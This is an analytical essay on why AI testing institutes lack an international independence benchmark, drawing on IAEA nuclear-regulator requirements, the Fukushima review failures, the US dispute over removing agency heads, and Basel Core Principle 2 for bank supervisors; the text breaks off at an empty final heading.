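# The missing international benchmark for the independence of AI testing bodies

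## AI testing bodies and what an independence benchmark consists of

For people who rely on its findings, an AI testing body is independent if the companies whose models it tests cannot steer its tests or reports. Other fields have written standards for judging the independence of overseers. Experts from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) use such a standard when they review a country's nuclear regulator, and the IAEA's 2024 report on the United Kingdom has a separate section on the establishment of the regulatory body and its independence. Reviewers of a government AI institute would have no comparable standard to use.

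The institutes do share guidance on method. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, meaning organisations that test models they did not develop. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) covers topics from choosing the purpose of a test to debugging its code, but none of its headings concerns the evaluator's independence. Independence is also missing from its long list of topics that are out of scope, which includes adversarial testing, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results. The closest passage advises evaluators who work for private firms to consider the firm's business objectives. For example, a company that screens job applicants may care more about missing good candidates or more about letting weak ones through. This advice is sensible when the client is buying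 an AI system, but if the client built the model, the evaluator also needs a rule about how far the client's objectives may shape the test. According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the members plan further guidance with particular attention to AI agents, so the next document will probably be technical too.

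### What the institutes do, and how they get the models

An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models or develops methods for testing them. The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a 2026 opinion piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Marta Granados Hernández adds Germany, Brazil, Israel and China as countries that have since set up their own institutes. *AI Safety Institutes*, a post from around mid-2024 on the OECD's AI policy site, lists three main functions: evaluating AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies and researchers.

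Most institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. Granados Hernández reports that the British institute has agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that it was the only body outside the United States to get access to Claude Mythos when Anthropic judged the model too dangerous to release. (She is a Google Public Policy Fellow, and the institute she praises tests Google's models.) The institute published its evaluation within a week, but it cannot impose decisions on a company. The EU's AI Office is the exception, since it can request information from developers and apply sanctions under the EU's AI Act. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, an overview from around the end of 2024, distinguishes the AI Office from all the other institutes by its regulatory authority.

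That difference is one of role, and the terms for roles in AI oversight are used loosely. A tester runs experiments on a product and reports the results. METR, a research institute in Berkeley that tests whether models could replicate on their own, is a tester. An auditor checks an organisation's records or conduct against stated criteria and gives an opinion, as an accounting firm does with a company's annual accounts. A certifier attests that a product or an organisation meets a published standard, such as ISO 9001 for quality management. A regulator has legal authority to set conditions on an activity and enforce them. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, can keep a drug off the market.

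Writers on AI often blur the roles of auditor, regulator and tester. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, note that what they call a risk evaluation is what others call an audit. The distinction matters because each role's independence is vulnerable in a different way. A company chooses and pays its auditor. A regulator can gain access without the company's goodwill, but its powers give firms and ministers a strong reason to put pressure on it. A tester with no powers gives them less reason to do so, but it may depend on the company for access to what it tests.

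### Capture, and independence on paper and in practice

An overseer is captured when it serves the interests of those it oversees instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its best-known form in 1971, in what scholars call the capture theory of regulation. Under this theory, regulated firms have the motive and the resources to influence what an agency does. Even without bribes, an agency that gets its information, recruits and sense of what is reasonable from one industry can come to see matters as that industry does.

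Laws try to prevent this by giving agencies autonomy, but a law may not describe what happens in practice. Formal independence is the autonomy a body has under the legal texts that set it up. Actual, or de facto, independence is the autonomy it shows in its day-to-day behavior. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) divides actual independence into two parts, and an agency needs both: it forms its own preferences, and it can act on them without outside constraint. An institute whose staff privately think a model is dangerous but cannot publish lacks the second part. An institute that publishes freely may still lack the first if its staff have absorbed the developers' view of which risks are serious, and this is much harder for an outsider to detect.

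A benchmark also has to specify whom a testing body should be independent from. Much of the existing work measures independence from politicians. *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies* presents an index that covers only independence from governments, parliaments, parties and individual politicians, although it acknowledges that an agency can also be independent of industry, civil society groups or the public. Gilardi and Maggetti separately assess each agency's actual independence from politicians and from the firms it regulates. For AI institutes, the main concern is independence from firms, so findings about politicians can be applied only with some care.

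*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) is the study most directly relevant to the design of a benchmark. It compared 16 regulatory agencies in Western Europe to test whether formal independence was necessary or sufficient for actual independence. It used fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each case a degree of membership in a set, such as "formally independent agencies", instead of a plain yes or no. A condition is necessary if it is present at least as strongly as the outcome in every case, and sufficient if the outcome is present at least as strongly as the condition in every case. The study found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the decisive influences were the agency's stage of life, the number of veto players in the country (actors whose agreement a policy change requires) and the agency's part in European networks of regulators.

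Gilardi and Maggetti later set out the scores for independence from politicians of 16 financial, competition and telecoms regulators in ten countries. Fitting a straight line through them gives

actual independence = 0.32 + 0.37 × formal independence,

with a standard error of 0.43 on the slope and an R² of 0.05. Differences in legal status, in other words, account for about a twentieth of the variation in behaviour. The German financial regulator and the Swedish competition authority seemed more independent in practice than on paper. The Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong legal guarantees that did not seem to translate into much.

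The law may still matter despite this result. Because the standard error is larger than the slope, the sixteen cases are compatible with no relationship and also with quite a strong one. A factor can also help without being necessary or sufficient, as exercise does for health. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied agencies from seven sectors in seventeen Western European countries and concluded that formal independence is an important determinant of actual independence from politicians, alongside the rule of law and the number of veto players. To cover so many agencies, they needed proxies that were easy to measure. One was the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of agency chief. The other was the turnover of chiefs, with an average tenure of four years scoring 0.25. Both are crude, and neither can detect the influence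 of an industry, but a reviewer can check them from public records.

Hanretty and Koop also explain why an agency can be more or less independent in practice than its statute suggests. Drafters in Commonwealth countries tend to give ministers wide powers over agencies on the understanding that ministers will rarely use them. Elsewhere, politicians are used to ignoring provisions that get in their way. A reviewer who read only the statutes would underrate the independence of the first kind of agency and overrate that of the second.

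Two of Gilardi and Maggetti's other findings may be relevant to AI institutes. They link a regulator's age to its independence from politicians, and the oldest AI institutes date only from November 2023. They also report that the regulators most independent of industry were heavily involved in European networks, which supplied expertise and potential allies. The Network could conceivably do the same for AI institutes, but the evidence comes from regulators, and nobody has shown that the finding applies to bodies without legal powers.

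Even actual independence does not guarantee good performance. LSE's *Delegating political powers to regulatory agencies does not guarantee better policy enforcement* (2015) reports a statistical analysis that found no significant effect of national competition authorities' independence on foreign investment or inflation. It acknowledges that the analysis may have missed actual independence, the kind that matters. But Gilardi and Maggetti regard Britain's Financial Services Authority as independent both on paper and in fact, and it was still publicly blamed for failing to prevent the financial crisis that began in 2008. An institute could therefore pass an independence benchmark and still run poor evaluations.

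### The channels of influence

If legal status is an unreliable guide to independence, a benchmark has to examine the ways others can influence a testing body. Gilardi and Maggetti's indicators cover several of these, and AI testing adds some that studies of regulators had less reason to consider.

The most familiar part of an independence benchmark is the budget. A reviewer would want to know who sets it and whether they could cut it after an unwelcome report. Existing indices need to be applied carefully here. Gilardi's index of formal independence measures distance from politicians, so it counts income from outside the government, including fees from regulated firms, in an agency's favour. For a private evaluator that depends on fees from AI developers, the same kind of income threatens its independence.

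The benchmark would also record how long the head serves, who chooses and can dismiss the head, and whether the term is renewable. A head who needs the minister's signature to stay on has a reason to keep the minister content. The mandate is a less visible influence, since whoever writes it decides what the body looks for. Digital Watch pointed out that the American institute operated under a presidential order, so its directives could change with each administration.

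AI institutes can hardly stop staff from moving between the industry and its overseer (the "revolving door"), because they compete for engineers with far richer companies that already employ many of the experts. The British institute recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which Granados Hernández says helped build the companies' trust. Digital Watch reports that many members of Japan's institute, including some of its leaders, work there part-time while keeping their industry jobs. This gives the institute current knowledge but also creates a conflict of interest. A ban on industry experience would probably leave an institute unable to do its work, so a workable criterion would more likely specify who may test which company's models, and how long after leaving that company.

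A voluntary tester is most vulnerable to pressure over its access to models. The form of access limits what a tester can find. Black-box access shows only the model's answers, while white-box access also shows its internal workings. Testing a model before its developer has finished tuning it can reveal things that later training hides. *AI Safety Institutes* warns that the access companies grant voluntarily may be too limited for a thorough evaluation. A developer that can refuse access to its next model also has leverage over the report on the current one, even if nobody mentions it. Outsiders may not know that a relationship exists. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six private evaluators of advanced AI in September 2023, they had to record the partners of four as unknown.

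Control over publication is hard to assess because there are good reasons to withhold some information. In a piece that AISI summarises, the Canadian institute argues for as much transparency as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards, and test data that developers might train on. But outsiders can't tell whether a passage was removed for security or to spare a company embarrassment. Who removed the text and whether anyone else can see the full version therefore matter more than how much was removed.

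The last channel is pressure from the body's own government. Gilardi and Maggetti suggest that an agency cannot serve both government and industry, so one under tight political control should be well insulated from industry. That is somewhat reassuring if the government and the companies want different things, but much less so if the government wants its own companies to win. In February 2026, NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses the American institute, stated that the institute would use the Network's discussions to advocate for American interests and for rigorous measurement science. These aims are usually compatible, but they would conflict if an honest test showed an American model to be more dangerous than a foreign rival. An institute could then yield to its government even if no company had asked it to.

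### From a principle to a benchmark

Almost everyone agrees that testers should be independent, which is easy to do because the principle does not yet require anything of anyone. Turning it into a benchmark means answering five questions.

1. Whom does it address? The duty might fall on the government that funds an institute, on the institute's head, on private evaluators, or on the developers who grant access.
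2. What criteria does it set? A criterion is something a body can fail, such as a minimum term for its head or a ban on testing a recent employer's models.
3. What evidence counts? Statutes and contracts show formal independence. Evidence of actual independence has to come from conduct: drafts compared with published reports, early departures of chiefs, refusals of access and what followed them.
4. Who judges? The body might assess itself, or the judge might be a panel of foreign counterparts, an accreditation body or a court.
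5. What follows from failure? The consequence could be as mild as a published recommendation or as severe as losing the right to test.

In an invented case, a group of governments signs a declaration that says "testers should be independent", and one of them has a testing institute with forty staff. The ministry of industry funds the institute and appoints its head for a renewable two-year term. Six of the forty staff are on leave from a company whose models the institute tests. The company supplies those models under an agreement it can end with a month's notice, and it reads every report before publication.

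The minister can say that the institute complies, since no company pays for it, while a critic can point to the six and say that it does not. Both readings fit the sentence, which doesn't specify whether the minister, the head of the institute or the company would have to change anything. It contains no rule on secondments or the length of a term, and it doesn't specify whether a reviewer should be satisfied with the text of the access agreement or should ask what the company got removed from the last three reports. Nobody has the job of asking, and if somebody did ask and the answer was bad, the institute could still test the company's next model on the same terms.

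## Nuclear regulators: the IAEA requirement of effective independence

Article 8(2) of the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) requires each member state to take appropriate steps to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of its nuclear regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Article 8(1) adds that the regulator must have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. According to the IAEA, the convention entered into force on 24 October 1996. Since agreeing on Article 8(2) in 1994, governments have supplemented its single sentence with requirements, guidance and visits by foreign experts, which makes nuclear regulation a good example of how a general principle becomes a benchmark.

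The wording of Article 8(2) requires separate functions but not separate organisations, so a regulator could be in the same ministry as a promoter as long as the separation was effective. The convention does not define "effective". This omission was partly deliberate, since the preamble commits the parties to fundamental principles rather than detailed standards.

The IAEA's 2018 guide *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (GSG-12) describes three levels of IAEA safety standards. Safety Fundamentals contain principles, Safety Requirements turn the principles into "shall" statements, and Safety Guides use "should" to recommend ways of meeting the requirements, though a state may use equivalent measures instead. Principle 2 of the Fundamental Safety Principles (2006), which the IAEA's *Establishing the Infrastructure for Radiation Safety* quotes, calls for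 a legal and governmental framework "including an independent regulatory body". Reviewers use Requirement 4 of the IAEA's *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (GSR Part 1) as the benchmark for independence. The IAEA published this Safety Requirements document in 2010 and revised it in 2016.

The standards bind the IAEA in its own operations, and they bind states in operations that the IAEA assists. For other operations, each government decides how much of the standards to adopt in its own law.

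### Requirement 4, paragraph by paragraph

Requirement 4 obliges the government to ensure that the regulator is effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from entities whose responsibilities or interests could unduly influence those decisions. Under paragraph 2.7, an independent regulator is still part of the state and will never be entirely separate from other government bodies. The government must let the regulator do its statutory job without undue pressure or constraint.

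Paragraph 2.8 sets six conditions. To be effectively independent, a regulator must

- have sufficient authority and sufficient competent staff;
- have access to enough money to discharge its responsibilities;
- be able to make its own judgements and decisions at every stage of a facility's life, including during an accident;
- be free from pressures that come from political circumstances or economic conditions, and from pressure by government departments, licence holders or other organisations;
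- be able to give independent advice and reports on safety to the government, up to its highest levels;
- be able to deal directly with foreign regulators and international organisations.

Staffing and funding account for much of the difference between "independent" and "effectively independent". A regulator with complete legal autonomy still has to believe what the operator tells it if none of its staff can check a reactor design. The weakness of these conditions is that "sufficient" is not quantified. GSR Part 1 does not set a ratio of inspectors to reactors, for instance, so a reviewer has to find out what work the regulator has left undone and decide whether that is too much.

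Paragraph 2.9 bars a government from giving the regulator any responsibility that might compromise its regulation of safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission would not have met this requirement, because it both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the licensing work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

Under paragraph 2.10, the regulator's staff may not have any direct or indirect interest in a facility or licence holder beyond what their work requires. This clearly bars an inspector from owning shares in a power company, but it is less clear whether it covers an inspector who hopes to work for that company in two years. Where a state runs reactors itself, paragraph 2.11 requires the regulator to be separate from, and effectively independent of, the department that operates them.

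The same chapter of GSR Part 1 requires the government to give the regulator legal power to demand all necessary safety information from a licence holder, including a supplier's proprietary information, and to inspect suppliers' premises.

### What GSG-12 adds

GSG-12 gives two reasons for independence. The main one is to let regulators reach judgements and take enforcement action without unwarranted pressure from interests that may conflict with safety. The other is credibility, which requires the public to regard the regulator as independent of both the organisations it regulates and the agencies and industry groups that promote nuclear technology. The guide still recommends a "frank, open and formal relationship" with licence holders.

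Its paragraphs on funding are the most useful for a reviewer, because public records can show whether a regulator meets them. The law should define how the regulator is financed. Fees for regulatory work may contribute to the budget, but the regulator should not depend on fines, presumably because it would then profit from finding violations. No part of government responsible for developing, promoting or operating nuclear technology should decide or approve the budget. The government may fix the total, but the regulator should have the authority to distribute the money among its activities. Otherwise, a government could leave the total unchanged and cut only the funding for inspections.

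The guide also recommends protecting decisions from interference, for example by recording and circulating each one with its legal and technical justification. A minister who wanted a different decision would then also need someone to sign a different technical justification. To keep the regulator accountable, the IAEA suggests a direct reporting line to the highest levels of government, regular audits, and peer reviews with published results.

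The guide emphasises competence more than most discussions of independence do. According to the guide, a regulator's independence "depends greatly" on what its staff know. They should understand the relevant science and technology, the organisations they regulate, and the legal framework they apply. They should be able to assess the outside advice they buy.

None of the guide's seventeen paragraphs on independence covers how a government should choose the regulator's head, how long the head should serve or what grounds justify dismissal. They also set no waiting period for staff who move between the regulator and the industry. A reviewer can still raise these matters under the general ban on pressure, but has no specific criterion to cite.

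### Regulators and their advisers

Requirement 4 applies only to a "regulatory body", which the IAEA defines by legal power. Article 2 of the IAEA convention defines it as a body that the state has legally empowered to license nuclear installations and to regulate any stage of their life, from the choice of a site to decommissioning. The IAEA's *Licensing Process for Nuclear Installations* similarly describes an authority that the government has designated and given legal authority. The definition requires neither expertise nor independence. A laboratory with unmatched knowledge of reactor steel would not be a regulatory body without this legal power, and an agency that had the power would be one even if it approved every application without reading it.

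GSG-12 lists seven core functions of a regulatory body: writing regulations and guides, authorisation, review and assessment, inspection, enforcement, emergency preparedness, and communication with interested parties. An organisation that only examines designs and reports on them performs part of the review and assessment function.

A separate IAEA rule, Requirement 20 of GSR Part 1, lets a regulator obtain technical or other expert advice, but the regulator remains responsible for the decision. Many countries have a permanent technical support organisation to provide this advice. In France, for example, the Institute for Radiological Protection and Nuclear Safety analysed reactor safety for the regulator but could not issue licences. The government merged the two in January 2025.

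The paragraphs under Requirement 20 require advisory bodies to give the regulator independent advice. If the regulator sets up a dedicated support organisation, there must be clear limits on how far the regulator can direct its work, so that the organisation is protected from the regulator as well as from the industry. Other outside support requires a formal contract.

Under the rules on conflicts of interest, the regulator must first arrange for advisers who have no conflict. If the country has none, it must look for them in other states or international organisations. If the only experts have interests that may conflict with the regulator's, it may still consult them, but it must monitor the process and check the advice for signs of the conflict. A small country whose reactor experts all work for the operator can therefore comply. This is more realistic than a flat ban, and it is probably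 the part of the nuclear standards closest to the position of a technical body without powers. But the rules depend on a regulator that receives the advice, checks it and answers for the result.

### How a review works

One way governments review each other's nuclear regulators is through the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Each party submits a report for review meetings held at least every three years. Other parties can discuss the report and ask for clarification, but the debates are confidential. The public gets a summary that the parties adopt by consensus, so a government can keep criticism of itself out of it.

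The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) is more thorough. The IAEA can send a team only if the government invites one. After the invitation, the regulator assesses itself against the IAEA's standards by answering a set of detailed questions, and sends the answers to the team with its laws and procedures. The team is mainly senior staff from other countries' regulators, along with IAEA officials. They usually spend one to two weeks in the country, interviewing the regulator and other parts of government, talking to licence holders and watching inspections.

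The team makes three kinds of findings. It makes a recommendation when the country has not fully met a requirement, and cites the relevant paragraph. A suggestion is a milder proposal for improvement, and a good practice is something for other countries to copy. Governments normally let the IAEA publish the report. They can then invite a follow-up mission, usually two to four years later, which records which recommendations and suggestions the country has dealt with.

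Missions vary in how closely they examine independence. In the IAEA's 2024 report on the United Kingdom, the section on the regulator's independence is less than a page long. The team may have had little to criticise, but the short section also suggests that a mission does not investigate whether others influence the regulator. The format makes such an investigation difficult, because the team starts from the regulator's account of itself and has only a few days to check it. Its members also know that colleagues from the host country may one day review them.

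### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan is the hardest case for the benchmark. From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), an agency within the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, regulated the country's reactors. It was attached to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, the part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission, in the Cabinet Office, checked NISA's reviews.

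An IRRS team that visited Tokyo in June 2007 applied the requirement then in force, from 2000, that a regulator be effectively independent of bodies responsible for promoting nuclear technology. The team concluded that NISA was effectively independent of the energy agency, in line with that requirement, and suggested that Japan could reflect this more clearly in its legislation. It also wanted the government to clarify how NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission divided their work. The reviewers thus treated an arrangement that later became notorious largely as a problem of legal drafting.

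In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa to investigate. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO. It found that the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power, but had not made TEPCO act.

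Much of what the commission described was capture that an organisation chart would not show. NISA had less expertise than the companies it regulated and relied on theirs. In the early 1990s the Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, decided that plants did not have to prepare for a long loss of all power. It then asked the operators to write the justification. So moving NISA to another ministry would not have been enough.

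The Diet replaced both bodies in September 2012 with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its chair and four commissioners with the consent of both houses. The authority is attached to the Ministry of the Environment, and the law restricts the return of its staff to ministries that promote nuclear power, a practice that had been routine at NISA. An IRRS team that visited in January 2016 praised Japan for quickly establishing an independent and transparent regulator with greater powers. Its main criticisms were about competence and inspection. The team wanted the authority to attract and train more qualified staff, and the government to change the law so that inspectors could work more freely.

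The IAEA's revision of its standards after the accident implies that the requirement was sound and that the reviewers misjudged the facts in 2007. Its description of the revised *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* reports that the review of the standards "revealed no significant areas of weakness" and led to only a small set of amendments. This explanation has some merit, because it takes a generous reading to find a regulator effectively independent of a body to which it is attached. But the IAEA wrote the requirement and ran the 2007 mission, so it is not a neutral judge of either.

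The wording of the requirement probably deserves more of the blame than the IAEA's review suggests. Reviewers could judge NISA "effectively independent" from a general impression of how the ministry worked, because the requirement did not list facts that would count against NISA whatever their impression. GSG-12 later supplied one by recommending that a ministry that promotes nuclear power not decide or approve the regulator's budget. A regulator inside that ministry would have difficulty meeting this condition. But the guidance came eleven years after the mission and is only a recommendation. Even with it, a reviewer could miss what happened with the loss-of-power rule unless someone asked who had drafted the justification.

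### The American dispute

A current dispute in the United States tests the benchmark against pressure from the head of government rather than from a ministry or a company. On 18 February 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which covers agencies that Congress designed to be independent of the White House, including the NRC. These agencies must now send significant draft regulations to the White House for review. The White House budget director sets performance standards for the agencies' heads and may adjust the agencies' spending on particular activities to advance the president's priorities. Agency staff must follow the president's and the attorney general's interpretations of the law.

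Then the commissioners lost much of their job security. In June 2025 the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, even though the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The law on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, lists the same three grounds. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* recounts how Rebecca Slaughter, a dismissed FTC commissioner, sued, arguing that none of the grounds applied to her. A district court ordered her reinstatement, relying on Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 Supreme Court precedent.

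The Supreme Court overruled that precedent on 29 June 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court held by six votes to three that the limits on removing FTC commissioners violate the Constitution. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the holding as covering the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices lack such power, but Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that his examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve. The NRC issues licences and penalises violations, so it would be hard to argue that it lacks executive power. The president can very probably now remove its commissioners without cause.

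It is hard to say whether the United States still meets Requirement 4. The clearest conflict is over spending. GSG-12 recommends that the regulator distribute its own budget among its activities, but the order lets the White House override that distribution. The ruling removes a protection against dismissal that is not part of Requirement 4 or the guide's paragraphs on independence. The administration could cite the guide in its favour, since the IAEA accepts that a regulator "cannot be absolutely independent" of the rest of government and recommends that it report to the highest levels of government.

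The critics are more convincing about pressure. The president wants many more reactors, and in May 2025 he ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactor licences within 18 months. He can now dismiss the people who judge the safety of the industry he promotes, which is close to what Article 8(2) was meant to prevent. A commissioner who knows this may yield without being told to. Still, the power to apply pressure isn't proof that a safety decision has changed, and paragraph 2.8 doesn't specify whether a reviewer must find a changed decision or only the power to apply pressure. An IRRS team reviewed the NRC in 2010 and another returned in 2014, long before these events, and a new mission would need an invitation from the US government.

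### The five questions

The IAEA requires governments to create a nuclear regulator, give it powers and money, and keep it separate from those who promote nuclear power. The regulator's staff must not hold interests in what they regulate, and the regulator is responsible for conflicts of interest among its advisers.

Some of the criteria can be checked against facts, such as whether a ministry that promotes nuclear power controls the regulatory body's budget, or whether an inspector owns shares in a company the body regulates. Others, including "sufficient" staff and freedom from "undue" influence, depend on the reviewer's judgement. GSR Part 1 contains the obligations, but much of what an outsider could verify is a recommendation in GSG-12.

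The evidence includes laws, budgets, the regulator's self-assessment, interviews and observed inspections. It covers both formal and actual independence, but formal independence is easier to establish in a short visit. Foreign regulators judge the evidence at the country's invitation. EU law requires member states to invite them at least once every ten years, whereas most other countries can put it off indefinitely.

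A regulator that fails to meet the requirement receives a published recommendation and may receive a follow-up visit. If parties to the convention disagree about what it means, Article 29 provides only for them to consult one another. No reviewer can suspend a regulator's authority to license reactors. NISA kept its authority until September 2012, and a harsher review in 2007 would not by itself have removed it.

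## Bank supervisors: Basel Core Principle 2 and its grades

The international standard for bank supervisors resembles the nuclear one in content, but assessors who apply it must give grades. It has 29 Core Principles, and Principle 2 covers the supervisor's independence. Assessors grade compliance with each principle on a four-level scale from "compliant" to "non-compliant".

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, issued the Core Principles in 1997 and revised them in 2006, 2012 and 2024. The committee cannot bind any country, but the vast majority of countries have endorsed the principles and committed to implementing them in full, according to its *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024). Principles 1 to 13 cover the supervisor's own powers, duties and methods, and Principles 14 to 29 cover the rules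 it should apply to banks, such as how much capital they must hold.

Supervisors endorsed the current version at a conference in Basel in April 2024, and it took effect immediately. Most of the changes concern risks to banks. The committee added an explicit limit on leverage, stricter expectations about surviving cyberattacks and other disruptions, and references to climate-related risk. It also made several optional criteria essential. After Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse collapsed in March 2023, the committee paid particular attention to whether supervisors act in time. Independence was not a theme of the revision. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which carries out many of the assessments, summarised the main changes for its board in an appendix to its *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* (2024). Principle 2 does not appear in that summary.

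### The nine criteria

Under Principle 2, a supervisor must have operational independence, transparent processes, sound governance, adequate resources and a budget process that does not undermine its autonomy. It must also account for its work and spending, and the law must protect it from lawsuits. The nine criteria in the Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024) specify these requirements in more detail.

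Criterion 1 requires legislation to set out the supervisor's independence, accountability and governance. It rules out government or industry interference that compromises that independence. The supervisor must have "full discretion" to set prudential policy (the rules that keep banks solvent) and to act against individual banks. Executive Order 14215 is hard to reconcile with this criterion because it requires American bank regulators to send significant draft rules to the White House for review.

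Criterion 2 fills a gap in the nuclear standards. It requires a transparent process for appointing and removing the supervisor's head, and a minimum term for the head. A government may dismiss the head early only for incapacity, misconduct or another reason specified in law, and it must publish the reason. If the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had supervised banks, an assessor could have cited this criterion when the president dismissed Christopher Hanson. Governments can still evade the criterion, because it doesn't set the length of the minimum term or limit which reasons a law may specify. For example, a statute that allowed dismissal for "loss of the minister's confidence" would comply with the wording.

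Criteria 3 and 4 cover accountability and internal governance. The supervisor must publish its objectives and priorities and account for its performance. It also needs internal checks on its decisions, a faster procedure for emergencies, and a governing body structured to avoid real or perceived conflicts of interest. Criterion 5 requires staff to follow rules on conflicts of interest and the use of confidential information, with sanctions for breaking them. Like the IAEA's guidance, the criterion sets no waiting period for people who move between the supervisor and the industry.

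Criterion 6 goes further than the nuclear standard's "sufficient" staff and money. The budget must cover

- enough staff, with skills that match the risks and importance of the banks they supervise;
- salaries that attract and keep qualified people;
- outside experts who are both skilled and independent;
- training, technology and travel.

The supervisor must be funded in a way that does not undermine its autonomy. The criterion does not specify who may approve the budget, whereas the IAEA's guide recommends keeping that decision away from any part of government that promotes the nuclear industry.

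Criteria 7 and 8, on reviewing staff skills every year and directing effort to the riskiest banks, have less to do with independence. Criterion 9 requires legal protection for staff who act in good faith, including against the cost of defending themselves. This protection also covers contractors and former staff. Without it, a bank could discourage an examiner just by threatening to sue.

The criteria assume that the supervisor has real powers. Under Principle 1, it must have full access to a bank's board, staff and records, and be able to impose sanctions and revoke a licence. Principle 2 protects the supervisor's freedom to use these powers.

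### How an assessor reaches a grade

The Basel Committee distinguishes essential criteria, which are minimum requirements for every country, from additional criteria, which are best practices for countries with more complex banks. A country's grades depend only on the essential criteria unless it chooses otherwise. Principle 2 has no additional criteria, so this choice cannot affect the grade for independence.

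The four grades have written definitions:

- Compliant: the country meets all the applicable essential criteria without significant deficiencies.
- Largely compliant: there are only minor shortcomings, and they raise no concern about the authority's ability and intention to correct them within a set time.
- Materially non-compliant: there are severe shortcomings despite formal rules, and supervision has clearly been ineffective, implementation is weak, or the authority's ability to comply is in doubt.
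- Non-compliant: the country has not substantively implemented the principle, it fails several essential criteria, or supervision is manifestly ineffective.

The committee acknowledges a wide gap between the grades "largely compliant" and "materially non-compliant", which it left on purpose to make assessors choose clearly between them. It does not want assessors to add up the criteria a country has met, since one failure may be much more serious than another. It also warns against comparing countries by their grades, because a country with large, complex banks has to do more to earn the same grade.

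Laws alone are not enough for a good grade. Assessors must establish whether a country meets the criteria in practice, so they ask how often the supervisor has forced a bank to correct a problem or how many licence applications it has refused. *Does regulatory and supervisory independence affect financial stability?* (Fraccaroli, Sowerbutts and Whitworth, 2020) gives three examples from IMF assessments of how practice can differ from the law. Germany's finance ministry approves the budget and internal organisation of the supervisor, BaFin, but the IMF found no evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin's supervisory decisions. Australia's parliament can strike down the supervisor's standards but had never done so. Turkey's supervisor had strong legal independence, yet the IMF identified several links with the government that together could allow political influence.

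The Australian parliament has not used its power to reject the supervisor's standards, but this is difficult to interpret. Parliament may respect the supervisor's judgement, or the supervisor may avoid proposing standards that parliament would reject, and an assessor would see no rejections in either case.

### The Financial Sector Assessment Program

The IMF and the World Bank apply the Core Principles in the Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP), through which they have examined national financial systems since 1999. The IMF requires 47 members with systemically important financial sectors to undergo a financial stability assessment under the program, 32 of them every five years and 15 every ten. But assessment against the Core Principles is voluntary for every country, including those 47.

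A country may get a detailed assessment with grades or a technical note, a narrower review of selected issues. In choosing between them, the IMF considers whether the standard or the country's financial system has changed, and how long ago the last graded assessment was. Grades can therefore become quite old. Switzerland had a graded assessment in 2014, a technical note in 2019 and another graded assessment in 2025.

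The supervisor first assesses itself. The Basel Committee recommends that two outsiders with strong supervisory backgrounds then assess it. Boher and Low did this in Iceland on a mission from 21 November to 9 December 2022, and their report is titled *Iceland* (2023). Assessors read laws, internal guidelines and, where confidentiality permits, files on individual banks. They also interview ministries, bankers and auditors, and their report must mention any information they asked for and did not get.

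The supervisor sees a full draft and has a right of reply. The committee wants the report to record disagreements but does not want the findings to be negotiated. A grade can reflect only what is already in place, so a promise of new legislation does not raise it.

The detailed report contains the grades, the findings on each criterion, the recommended actions and the authorities' response. A shorter version, the Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes, omits the grades on the grounds that readers cannot properly understand them without the comments. Iceland's detailed report came out in July 2023 alongside notes on stress testing, pension funds and other subjects, according to the Central Bank of Iceland's *IMF publishes Financial Sector Assessment Program reports on Iceland* (2023).

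### Two countries that fell short

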